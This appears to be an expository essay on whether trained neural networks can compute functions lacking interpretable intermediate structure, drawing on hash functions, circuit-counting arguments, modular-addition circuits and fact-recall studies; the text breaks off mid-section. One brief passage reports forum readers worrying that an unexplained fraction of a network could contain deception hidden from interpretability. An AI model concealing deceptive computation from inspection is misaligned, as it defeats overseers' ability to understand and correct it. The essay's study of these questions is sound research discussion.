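# Can neural networks compute things that have no intermediate structure to interpret?

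## What it would mean for a computation to have no intermediate structure

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer gives the answer. Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are its activations. Anyone with access to the network can inspect all of these, but reading a billion weights one at a time doesn't explain how the network works, so researchers look for a higher-level description with steps that a person can follow.

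The search for intermediate structure assumes that there is some to find. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a message into a short string that looks random, seem to have intermediate values that mean nothing to anybody. Recalling memorised facts may be another case, since an athlete's name contains little information about their sport. Whether networks can perform such computations, and whether training ever produces them, depends a good deal on which of at least three things "no structure" means.

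### Features, circuits and decompositions

A small example helps to fix the terms. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the number of 1s among them is odd and 0 if it is even. The operation XOR(x, y) outputs 1 exactly when its two input bits differ, which makes it the parity of two bits. The parity of four bits a, b, c and d is then

XOR(XOR(a, b), XOR(c, d)).

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first inner operation gives 1 because a and b differ, and the second gives 0 because c and d agree. The outer operation then gives 1, which is correct because the input has three 1s, an odd number.

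An interpretability researcher would hope to find the two inner values inside a network that had learned this task. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of a partial result, that a network represents in its activations, such as "a and b differ". A *circuit* is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable step of its computation, such as the few neurons that compute XOR(a, b). A *decomposition* is a description of the whole computation as simple steps whose intermediate values each have their own meaning. *Boolean circuit* is an older computer science term for any computation built from logic gates, whether or not a network is involved. The formula above is a Boolean circuit with three gates.

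In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse-engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing the parts, and checking the descriptions. They note that the field has no settled definition of "feature", so the one above is a working definition. One tool for finding features is a probe, a small model trained to read one chosen property off a network's activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of candidate features, without anyone having to choose the properties beforehand.

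The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes the usual goal as a graph of simple operations whose inputs and outputs one can read as features relevant to the domain of the problem. A different program for the same four-bit parity shows why relevance matters. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs have an odd number of 1s, so one can build eight detectors, each of which fires on exactly one of those inputs, and output 1 if any of them fires. Every intermediate value in this program has an exact meaning ("the input is 1011"), but that meaning concerns only one input, and reading all eight gives only the table of answers. The program also grows much faster than the XOR version. For twenty bits, the XOR version needs 19 gates and the detector version needs 524,288 detectors.

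One program can compute a function using useful intermediate values while another computes the same function without them. A claim that a computation lacks structure may be about the function, and cover every program that computes it, or only about a particular program. The two claims require quite different evidence.

### How a hash function is built

A hash function is a fixed public procedure that turns any input into a short string and is designed to be infeasible to invert. SHA-256, probably the best known, is one of seven in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the American standards agency NIST. It accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits and returns a 256-bit digest. NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that gives a particular digest, or to find two messages that give the same one. Such pairs must exist, since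 there are far more messages than digests, so NIST claims only that the search would take an impractical amount of computation.

The procedure starts by padding the message to a multiple of 512 bits and cutting it into blocks of that length. A block is sixteen words of 32 bits each, and a simple recipe of shifts, XORs and additions stretches the sixteen words to sixty-four, W₀ to W₆₃. There is also a running state of eight 32-bit words, A to H, whose starting values come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. The procedure then does the following sixty-four times, with t going from 0 to 63:

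T₁ = H + Σ₁(E) + Ch(E, F, G) + Kₜ + Wₜ

T₂ = Σ₀(A) + Maj(A, B, C)

The plus sign stands for addition that drops any carry beyond 32 bits. Ch uses each bit of its first word to choose between the matching bits of the other two. Maj takes the majority of three bits, position by position. Each Σ XORs three rotated copies of a word, and Kₜ is a constant taken from the cube root of a prime. After the two sums, every word of the state moves one place along (the old A becomes B, the old B becomes C, and so on), except that the new A is T₁ + T₂ and the new E is the old D plus T₁. At the end of the block, the procedure adds the state to its value before the block, and after the last block the state is the digest.

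Each step is simple enough to do on paper, and the scrambling comes from repeating it. Suppose that one bit of W₀ flips. T₁ changes in that position, and perhaps in a few more through carries, so A and E change. In the next step, Σ₀ copies the change in A to three positions and Σ₁ does the same with the change in E. The step after that spreads each of those changes again. Before long the change has reached all eight words, and the runs with and without the flipped bit have no more in common than two random strings. Flipping one input bit therefore flips about half of the output bits, which is called the *avalanche effect*.

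HAVAL, an older hash function from 1992, gives an idea of what it looks like. In its 256-bit version, changing the last word of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" to "cog" changes 120 of the 256 output bits. (Output that looks random is no proof of security, though. Cryptanalysts broke HAVAL in 2004.)

Cryptographers want this combination of a plain program and random-looking behaviour because it saves memory. *On Feistel Networks, S-Boxes, and Block Cipher Design* (1994), an early mailing-list post on ciphers, the keyed relatives of hash functions, explains that a cipher consisting of one huge table, with a 64-bit output for every 64-bit input, would be strong but would take up about 10^20 bytes. Designers therefore repeat small substitutions and mixing steps until the result looks like the huge table but fits in a tiny fraction of the space.

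### Three meanings of "no structure"

A *no-shortcut function* is one whose output nobody can predict much faster than by running the whole procedure. SHA-256 is the standard example, although there is no proof, only the failure of attacks so far. This property rules out explanation by summary. Parity can be summarized as "the output is 1 when the number of 1s is odd", which lets the reader skip the gates. No comparable sentence lets the reader skip the sixty-four steps of SHA-256, though anyone who has the program can still explain it step by step.

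A function built by repeating a simple rule many times can still have shortcuts. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Many of the patterns that form are stable or recurring, and an algorithm called Hashlife exploits this repetition to predict a cell a million steps ahead far faster than simulating every step. Designers of hash functions try to leave no such redundancy.

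Whether SHA-256 has a decomposition depends on how much one asks of "a meaning of their own". Every intermediate word has a local meaning, because it is defined exactly in terms of the words just before it. But nobody knows a way to describe the word A after step 40 in terms of the message that is much simpler than the forty steps, whereas XOR(a, b) is a simple property of the input. People who say that a hash function is all structure and people who say that it has none can agree on every fact about it and disagree only about whether local meaning is enough. It is enough for an engineer checking that a chip computes SHA-256 correctly, but someone who wants to predict what a system will do on untried inputs would also want a simpler description in terms of the input.

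A related notion in cryptography is the *pseudorandom function*, an efficient function with a secret key whose outputs, by definition, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*). Hash functions are public and have no secret key, and treating one as a truly random function is a heuristic that is known to fail in general. The key also matters for interpretability. An outsider who sees only the inputs and outputs of a pseudorandom function cannot efficiently find structure in them, but a researcher studying a network has all its weights, and if the network computes such a function without outside help, the key is somewhere in those weights.

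A *pure memorisation task* lacks structure in another way. Google DeepMind's team defines it as a task in which seen examples don't help with unseen ones, beyond revealing the base rates. Their clearest example is a set of points coloured red or blue at random. After seeing nine hundred points, you know roughly how common red is, but you can't use their positions to predict the colour of the next one. In language models, a good example is the canary string, a meaningless sequence of characters that people put into documents so that they can later check whether a model trained on them. A commenter on *Fact Finding*, the first post in the team's series on how models recall facts, notes that existing models can often reproduce some of these strings. Since no rule produces the characters, a model that reproduces them must have stored them.

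Pure memorisation cannot be explained by general features. If a property shared by many inputs helped determine the answer, a learner could use it on new inputs, and the task would not be pure memorisation. There may still be a shortcut in the sense of the previous paragraphs, because looking up an entry in a table is about as fast as computation gets. A random table has a long description but takes almost no time to use, unlike a hash function, which has a short program that takes many steps to run.

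An *obfuscated program* is a program rewritten to hide how it computes a function without changing the function. Barak and colleagues reprint the winner of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, by Frans van Dorsselaer, which translates between ordinary text and Morse code. It is a block of dense punctuation, one-letter variable names and arithmetic on character codes, and hardly anybody could tell what it is for by reading it. Yet Morse code is a short table, and any beginner could write a clear program for the same job. The obfuscation makes this particular program hard to explain, but the function is still simple, and somebody who watched the inputs and outputs for ten minutes would guess it. Barak and colleagues gave a partly negative answer to the mathematical question of how far this kind of hiding can go in principle.

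A network could pose any of these difficulties, or two at once, and they can be hard to distinguish from its inputs and outputs alone. Suppose two tables each list one bit for every possible 20-bit input. The bits in the first come from 1,048,576 coin tosses, and each bit in the second is the first bit of the input's SHA-256 digest. A learner that has seen half of either table will do no better than chance on the other half, unless it discovers that the second uses SHA-256. Any test on examples would therefore make both look like pure memorisation, even though a page of code can reproduce the second table. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the first table can reproduce it.

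### How many functions have a short program

A counting argument that Claude Shannon published in 1949 justifies the words "almost certainly". There are far fewer small programs than functions, so most functions have no small program that computes them.

A function that takes 20 bits and returns one bit is a table with 2^20 rows, or 1,048,576. Each row holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^20) such functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Now count the Boolean circuits. To write one down, it is enough to say for each gate which operation it performs and where its inputs come from. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, do the bookkeeping by turning the Boolean circuit into a list of instructions for a simple machine. For n input bits and s gates the list takes at most

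(s + 1) × (7 + log₂(n + s)) bits.

With n = 20 and s = 45,000, that comes to about 1,010,650 bits. A list of that length can describe at most 2^1,010,650 Boolean circuits, so these circuits compute at most that many of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Fewer than one function in 2^37,000 can be computed with 45,000 gates or fewer.

A function of n bits generally needs an estimated 2^n/n gates, or about 52,000 for 20 bits. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the lower bound for "most" functions. Lupanov showed in 1958 that as n grows, even the hardest function needs hardly more than 2^n/n gates. A typical function therefore needs about as many gates as the hardest one, and functions like parity, which needs only 19 gates for 20 bits, are vanishingly rare.

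The argument proves that hard functions are very common, but it does not identify one. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on hard functions, describes proving strong lower bounds for a concrete function as a famous open problem. Nobody has a method for proving that a given function lacks a much smaller Boolean circuit than the one we know, which is one reason why the no-shortcut property of SHA-256 remains a belief.

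SHA-256 needs something over 100,000 gates for a message that fits in one block, by a rough count of the additions and logical operations in the standard. A table for 20-bit messages needs roughly as many, so the procedure saves little or nothing at that length. For 64-bit messages, the procedure still needs the same number of gates, while a typical function needs around 3 × 10^17. Measured by the size of its program, then, SHA-256 is highly structured, even though its output looks disordered to someone without the program.

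The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights, a modest size today, has 1.6 × 10^10 bits of weights, so it can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) different functions, however it is trained. An arbitrary table with one-bit answers needs more bits than those weights contain once its inputs are 34 bits long. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token prompt carries about 47 bits. For prompts of three tokens or more, a network of this size can compute only a tiny share of all possible functions, and its weights describe its function in far fewer bits than a table would.

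A function computed by a network can therefore lack structure in the strictest sense, having no description much shorter than its own table, only if its domain is small. Some computations inside large networks do have small domains. Google DeepMind's team studied how one language model recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes, and a modern network could store a table of that size many times over even if its entries were random. On large domains, the counting argument guarantees a description that is short compared with the astronomically large table. That description may still contain a billion numbers, and the argument doesn't show whether they split into steps that mean anything.

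Researchers hold three views on this. The first is that trained networks inherit structure from the regularities in their data, so a hash function is a poor model of them. A more pessimistic view, which Google DeepMind's team defends for memorised facts, is that some learned computation has no useful intermediate description, so the lookup table itself is the best explanation available. The third is that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, though it may be too long or too strange for a person to read. These views differ on whether a network can represent something like the hash function MD5, and on whether gradient descent, the training method that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, would ever find it. They also differ on whether one can always recover a network's structure from its weights, and on what interpretability tools show when there is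 little or no structure to find.

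## The view that trained networks inherit structure from their data

An optimistic argument about interpreting trained networks appears in a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong about *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. *Zoom In* claims that image-recognition networks consist of features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. One reader asked whether Conway's Game of Life would count as interpretable if it started from a random grid. Another replied that many computations, including SHA-256, probably aren't interpretable, but that a trained network is not an arbitrary computation. This commenter argued that training fits a network to a world full of things like trees and cars, large structures that recur and behave in similar ways even though their small details differ, and that a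 network that models such a world could well reflect its structure.

Proponents of this view accept the pessimist's account of hash functions but argue that trained networks are different. Designers of hash functions try to remove every usable relation between input and output, whereas training adjusts a network's weights to exploit such relations.

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* develops the same thought more systematically. The hypothesis is that a few numbers can summarise a system of very many parts well enough for most predictions about its effects elsewhere. For example, we can predict a sled's speed without tracking its atoms. If that holds generally, people and machines that learn efficiently should tend to settle on the same summaries. Training on human-made data also favours shared summaries, because a network predicts English captions better if it represents pictures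 in terms that English has words for.

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how this might work for the months of the year. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so January is statistically close to both February and December and far from July. A network has a limited number of weights to capture a huge amount of text, and arranging the twelve months in a loop is a compact way to store these relations. Researchers have found such loops in language models for both months and days of the week.

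Goodfire also trained a network on images of a car in a valley and intervened on its activations. The network had to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up or down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. The curve was therefore part of how the network made its predictions, and it represented the car's position, which is about as easy to interpret as an intermediate value can be.

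### Deep learning as a search for programs

A second argument, from computer science, is Furman's hypothesis in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that deep learning is in effect a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The limit on inputs excludes a lookup table, which would be a single piece that takes all of them. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s that weights each possible explanation by the length of its program and favours the short ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Furman suggests that gradient descent arrives at similar results by a very different method.

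He begins by noting that most functions have no small program, yet networks of practical size classify million-pixel photographs well. He proposes that the functions people want from networks are exceptions because they can be built up from parts. Two mathematical results fit this proposal. If a small Boolean circuit can compute a function, a reasonably small network can compute it too. Also, some functions that a deep network represents compactly require exponentially many neurons in a shallow one, so the ability to work in successive steps matters.

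Direct evidence also comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah and his colleagues traced the neurons that feed a car detector and found detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, combined in the right spatial arrangement. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise many different objects.

A short program can still be unreadable, and a search for short programs could in principle find something like SHA-256, though it is unclear whether gradient descent could do so, and theory sets some limits on what it can find. The argument from the data is needed to conclude that the intermediate steps will mean something, because detecting wheels is a useful step in a short program for recognising cars.

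### How a network adds on a clock face

The best-understood example of a learned program is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with n = 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Experiments often use n = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers. A table of the answers, with the numbers in order, has obvious diagonal stripes. But the network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its order or its relation to the others. This is like seeing the table after someone has shuffled its rows and columns and renamed the answers, which makes it look patternless.

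In a typical experiment the network trains on 30% of the pairs. It soon gets all of these right while doing no better than chance on the rest, just as it would on a pure memorisation task. If training continues for thousands of steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100%, a phenomenon called grokking. Memorised answers could not produce that result, so the network must have found a rule.

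McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how Nanda and colleagues identified the rule in 2023. They studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, and found waves of three to eight different frequencies in its weights and activations. The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/n, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

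cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

Take 9 + 5 on the ordinary clock, with frequency 1. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Going past 12 on the circle leads back to 1, so the network never has to subtract 12.

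To choose an answer, the network compares this point with the point for every candidate c. It multiplies the two cosines, multiplies the two sines and adds the results, which gives the cosine of the angle between the points. Over all frequencies, the score is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. With a single frequency, however, the neighbouring answers score nearly as high, at 0.87 on the 12-hour clock and more than 0.998 when n = 113, so a little noise could make a wrong answer score highest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the remedy as running the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. The following example uses the 12-hour clock with frequencies 1, 3 and 5.

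| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The right answer scores 3 and no other scores above 0. Real networks work on this principle, though they give the frequencies unequal weights and follow the formula only approximately. Nanda and colleagues also checked their account by removing parts of the network and observing the effect, a method called ablation.

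This computation decomposes fully into stages that each have a meaning. The input values give the position of a number on a circle, the middle values give the position of the sum, and the final scores measure how far each candidate answer is from that sum. The network developed these stages after starting out with what was presumably a table of memorised answers.

### One algorithm or several?

Zhong and colleagues later found networks that average the two points on the circle and never compute the sum of the angles. For 9 and 5, the average lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2. They called this the pizza algorithm and the original the clock, and found that a single network could use both. If small networks solve even this task in several ways, researchers might have to analyse every network from scratch.

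McCracken and colleagues argue that the differences are only in the details. They trained multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers, without a transformer's attention mechanism) and transformers, each with one to four layers, and found the same abstract algorithm in all of them. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a classical result that identifies a number from its remainders. For example, one group of numbers below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, another group leaves 10 when divided by 13, and only the number 10 belongs to both groups.

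The clock example works similarly. Frequency 3 doesn't separate 2 from 6 or 10, because all three fall at the same point on its circle. Frequency 1 does, but it separates 2 only weakly from 1 and 3. Only 2 scores high at both frequencies. When n is prime, the groups are never exact, so a neuron responds strongly to some answers and more weakly to others nearby on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Clocks and pizzas then count as two ways of finding these groups and intersecting them.

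The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random, and that its top score should lead every other by more than a fraction δ of that score with probability at least ρ. It is enough that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives six frequencies, within the range that Nanda and colleagues observed. For n = 1,000,000, it gives only thirteen. McCracken and colleagues found the predicted logarithmic growth in trained networks, for both prime and composite n. Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable first step to convert the symbols into numbers were an exception, and learned about n/2 frequencies.

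How universal the algorithm looks depends on how abstractly it is described. The description "narrow the answer down in several ways and take the overlap" fits networks that do different arithmetic, and someone who wanted to edit a particular network would still need to know which arithmetic it used. The different networks do all use a few waves with interpretable meanings, which is what matters for the optimistic view.

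These waves also turn up outside the original experiment. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same modular addition circuit inside a network trained on a larger arithmetic task, where one neuron almost perfectly matched the wave theory predicted for frequency 11. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes reports of similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic, but says that explaining precisely why they emerge is still an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly explains this by attributing the frequency each neuron ends up with to its random starting weights.

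### Reading formulas from weights, and words from a large model

With modular addition, researchers needed to recognise waves before they could read anything. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, tried to read a computation directly from the weights, mainly by looking at which were positive, negative or zero. They trained small networks on Boolean formulas such as

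(x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄) OR (x₇ AND x₉).

A neuron can compute the first AND by adding x₃ and x₆, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adler and colleagues found that a network assigns each AND to a group of neurons, which they call a code, rather than to a single neuron. Each neuron in the group performs the same small computation. The groups overlap, so one neuron may help compute several unrelated ANDs, and its weights look meaningless on their own.

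The pattern is easier to see across the whole table of weights. If x₃ and x₆ have positive weights into the same set of neurons, and other inputs rarely share that set, then the network is probably using those neurons to compute x₃ AND x₆. By looking for such overlaps, Adler and colleagues fully recovered the computation of some of their networks, without running them on any input or training a sparse autoencoder. The networks subtract a learned amount, which need not be exactly 1 as in the textbook version.

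They also made the formulas longer until the networks failed. Accuracy broke down at about the point where the networks ran out of room for the codes. On these tasks, at least, there was no sign of an unstructured method that could take over. The result is narrow, because nearly all the networks had one hidden layer and nobody has read a large language model this way.

The evidence for large models is of a different kind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate content in Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a short summary of their work, explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts the model is poised to put into words by measuring an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged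 over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that this reportable content sits in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model uses this content for deliberate reasoning as well as for reporting, while most of its processing remains automatic.

The optimistic view predicts this kind of result, since nobody designed the model to have readable intermediate values. But the technology vendor Apolo, in its account of the paper, says the readable part accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. Variance is a crude measure of importance, and the rest may well be readable by other means. However, the lens is meant to find content the model could put into words, so its success is little evidence about content that words can't express.

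### Have researchers picked the easy cases?

Researchers knew the neat solution to most of these tasks before they started. Mathematicians have long described cyclic addition with waves, Adler and colleagues wrote their Boolean formulas themselves, and a network controlling the car in the valley has little to represent besides position and momentum. A field that concentrated on such tasks would have an impressive record even if only a small share of learned computations were readable. Furman concedes that results as clean and complete as these are very rare. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but wants it to analyse problems that really matter "rather than choosing only toy problems".

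The best reply comes from modular multiplication, such as a × b modulo 113. Networks trained on this task also grok, but earlier studies found that they used all the frequencies at once, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 17 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which is 21. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer had more than 85% of their signal at a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in their usual order.

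The network had turned multiplication into addition and then used the clock algorithm. Similar results held for ten different primes and, with n = 113, for about 80% of random starting points, with the other runs unexplained. Nguyen measured patterns in the network without altering them to test their role, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than for addition.

Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the exponents when the prime is very large, and some cryptography relies on this difficulty. But this network handles only 112 numbers, so it can store a position for each one. The first step of the algorithm is therefore close to a lookup table, and the readable structure begins with the step after it.

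Furman makes a similar point about tools with an experiment on a microprocessor that ran Atari games. If neuroscientists disable its transistors one at a time to see which games stop working, they learn very little about the games, even though the chip is certainly running a program, because one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Goodfire gives an example from language models, where words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a single curve. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into about two dozen features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and terms related to Norway, and the labels don't indicate that the words rhyme.

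These examples show that a failed search is weak evidence that no structure exists. They also make the optimistic view harder to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on the tool. Nguyen knew from number theory how to reorder the numbers, but no comparable theory exists for recognising sarcasm or giving medical advice.

Potts responds to a broader doubt, that good networks may be uninterpretable in principle. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with systems that are much harder to study. This is a good reason to keep trying, but the hash function SHA-256 is also a closed, deterministic system that people built, so these properties alone can't make a network interpretable.

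Generalisation is better evidence for the view. Nguyen's network gave the right answer for all 8,781 pairs it had not trained on, which no table of stored answers could do. A network that reliably succeeds on new inputs must be using some regularity they share with the training inputs, whether or not a researcher chose the task for its neatness. But a person may not be able to interpret that regularity, and it may not account for everything the network does.

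Readers in the *Zoom In* thread were already arguing in 2020 about what the unexplained part of a network might contain. One worried that researchers might learn to explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something important, such as deception. Another thought that anything so large could go unnoticed there only if something were actively obscuring it. A third doubted this, because a network that carries out an ordinary step-by-step procedure might be hard to unravel even if nobody was trying to hide it.

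The argument from the data is also weaker where the data are arbitrary. The text language models train on describes trees and cars, but it also contains telephone numbers, canary strings and the sports that particular athletes play. These cannot be derived from the large-scale structure of the world, so a network that recalls them has much less structure to inherit.

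## The view that some learned computation has no useful intermediate description

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), agrees that training finds programs but doubts that they are tidy. He argues that small programs often behave in very complicated ways, and that training keeps whatever complicated behaviour happens to give the right answers. If he is right, arbitrary facts in the data are only part of the problem, because a network could compute even an orderly function in a way that people cannot interpret.

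His argument rests on *computational irreducibility*, which a cellular automaton can illustrate. In its simplest form, a cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if any of the three is black. One black cell becomes three, then five, and after t steps there are 2t + 1 of them, so nobody has to run the rule to know what row 1,000 looks like. Under rule 30, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the new colour is

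left XOR (middle OR right).

Starting from one black cell, the rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues in a sequence that looks random. Nobody knows a much faster way to find its colour after a million steps than to work out all the rows in between. A process with no such shortcut is called computationally irreducible, and it is closely related to the no-shortcut functions that cryptographers want. People believe rule 30 is irreducible but, as with SHA-256, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

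### Solutions that happen to work

Wolfram trained systems much simpler than neural networks to see what training does. One was a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule is a list of 27 outcomes, one for each combination of three cells. The goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. He started from a rule that does nothing, changed one outcome at a time at random, and discarded any change that took the lifetime further from 40. This worked, and different random changes led to different rules. He could not find in any of them the kind of mechanism an engineer would build.

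He also trained what he calls rule arrays, in which each cell has its own choice of rule at each step, such as AND or XOR. These choices correspond to a network's weights. After 50,000 random changes, one array came close to computing a simple function with a few jumps, but he again could not identify a mechanism.

The most useful comparison is between arrays that do the same job. Rule 30 can also be written as

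left XOR middle XOR right XOR (middle AND right),

and Wolfram laid this formula out as an array that a reader can follow from step to step. Random changes found smaller arrays for such functions, and an exhaustive search found smaller ones still, but neither kind shows how it works. He compares a trained system to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. He expects "pockets of computational reducibility", such as the smooth curves that appear when one plots a large network's error during training, but no "general narrative explanation" of what the system does. He also thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would cost it much of its power.

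Wolfram shows that training can produce unreadable solutions to easy problems. It is less clear that these solutions are irreducible, since he judges this largely by how complicated the pictures look. Nguyen's multiplication network also looked patternless until somebody reordered the numbers. The training method matters too. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, he got a mechanical solution to a lifetime problem, but the same method got stuck on the function with jumps. Neural networks learn by yet another method, gradient descent.

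Explaining a computation is also different from predicting its result. Running a network on one input takes very little time, so a shortcut to a single answer would have little value. People want an explanation because it covers inputs they haven't tried. Wolfram has some evidence on this point too. When he altered the starting row of a trained array a little at a time, he found no simple description of which alterations changed the result.

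### Does a trained network have a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how much information a network contains. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand that code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by referring to the weights themselves.

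Lillicrap and Kording tie understanding to compactness. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long written instructional books on Go without finding a comparable set of rules. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that an unbeatable set of rules for Go would have a long tail, so the rules left out of any short list would still matter a great deal.

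They think this is because most of the information in a trained network comes from a world full of peculiarities. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and none of this follows from a general principle. They also reject a comparison with physics that resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, but each cell in a brain may be unique and still be affected by events as far back as birth.

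But a long description can still be readable. An encyclopaedia is hard to compress to a page, yet every sentence in it makes sense, and a network might likewise consist of a hundred thousand steps that each mean something. Lillicrap and Kording's argument therefore counts more against explaining a network briefly than against breaking it into meaningful steps. They add that the compressed image networks of the time, which still had about 100,000 adjustable numbers, were no easier for people to understand, but they leave open the possibility that somebody may one day understand such a network.

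They propose a practical test for a useful "intermediate language" for networks. It should let people write code that constructs a good network directly, without training. Researchers have since done this for one task, storing facts, but only after a determined attempt to understand how a trained model stores them had failed.

### How a language model recalls an athlete's sport

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published five posts about that attempt, beginning with *Fact Finding*. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the correct completion was "basketball".

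They chose facts because they expected *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A model can always benefit from storing more facts, so it is useful to pack them tightly. The model also has to treat an athlete's name as a unit, since facts about other people called Michael or Jordan don't show which sport Michael Jordan plays.

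A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each word separately. The team found that early attention layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. The MLP layers there then look up the sport, and later attention layers fetch it when the prompt asks for it. By ablating other parts of the model, the team narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. For athletes with two-token names, these layers took as input the sum of two lists of numbers, one for each name, and gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set.

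The Google DeepMind researchers now had a small, accurate piece of a real model and knew exactly what it did. They still had to explain how the five layers did it, so they tested two hypotheses.

In the first, which they called single-step detokenization, each neuron detects whole names by itself. One neuron might be an AND gate for "Michael" and "Jordan", like those in Adler and colleagues' networks. To save space, the same neuron could also detect "Tim Duncan". It would then respond to "Tim Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" too, but each athlete would have a different set of neurons, so these errors would tend to cancel out.

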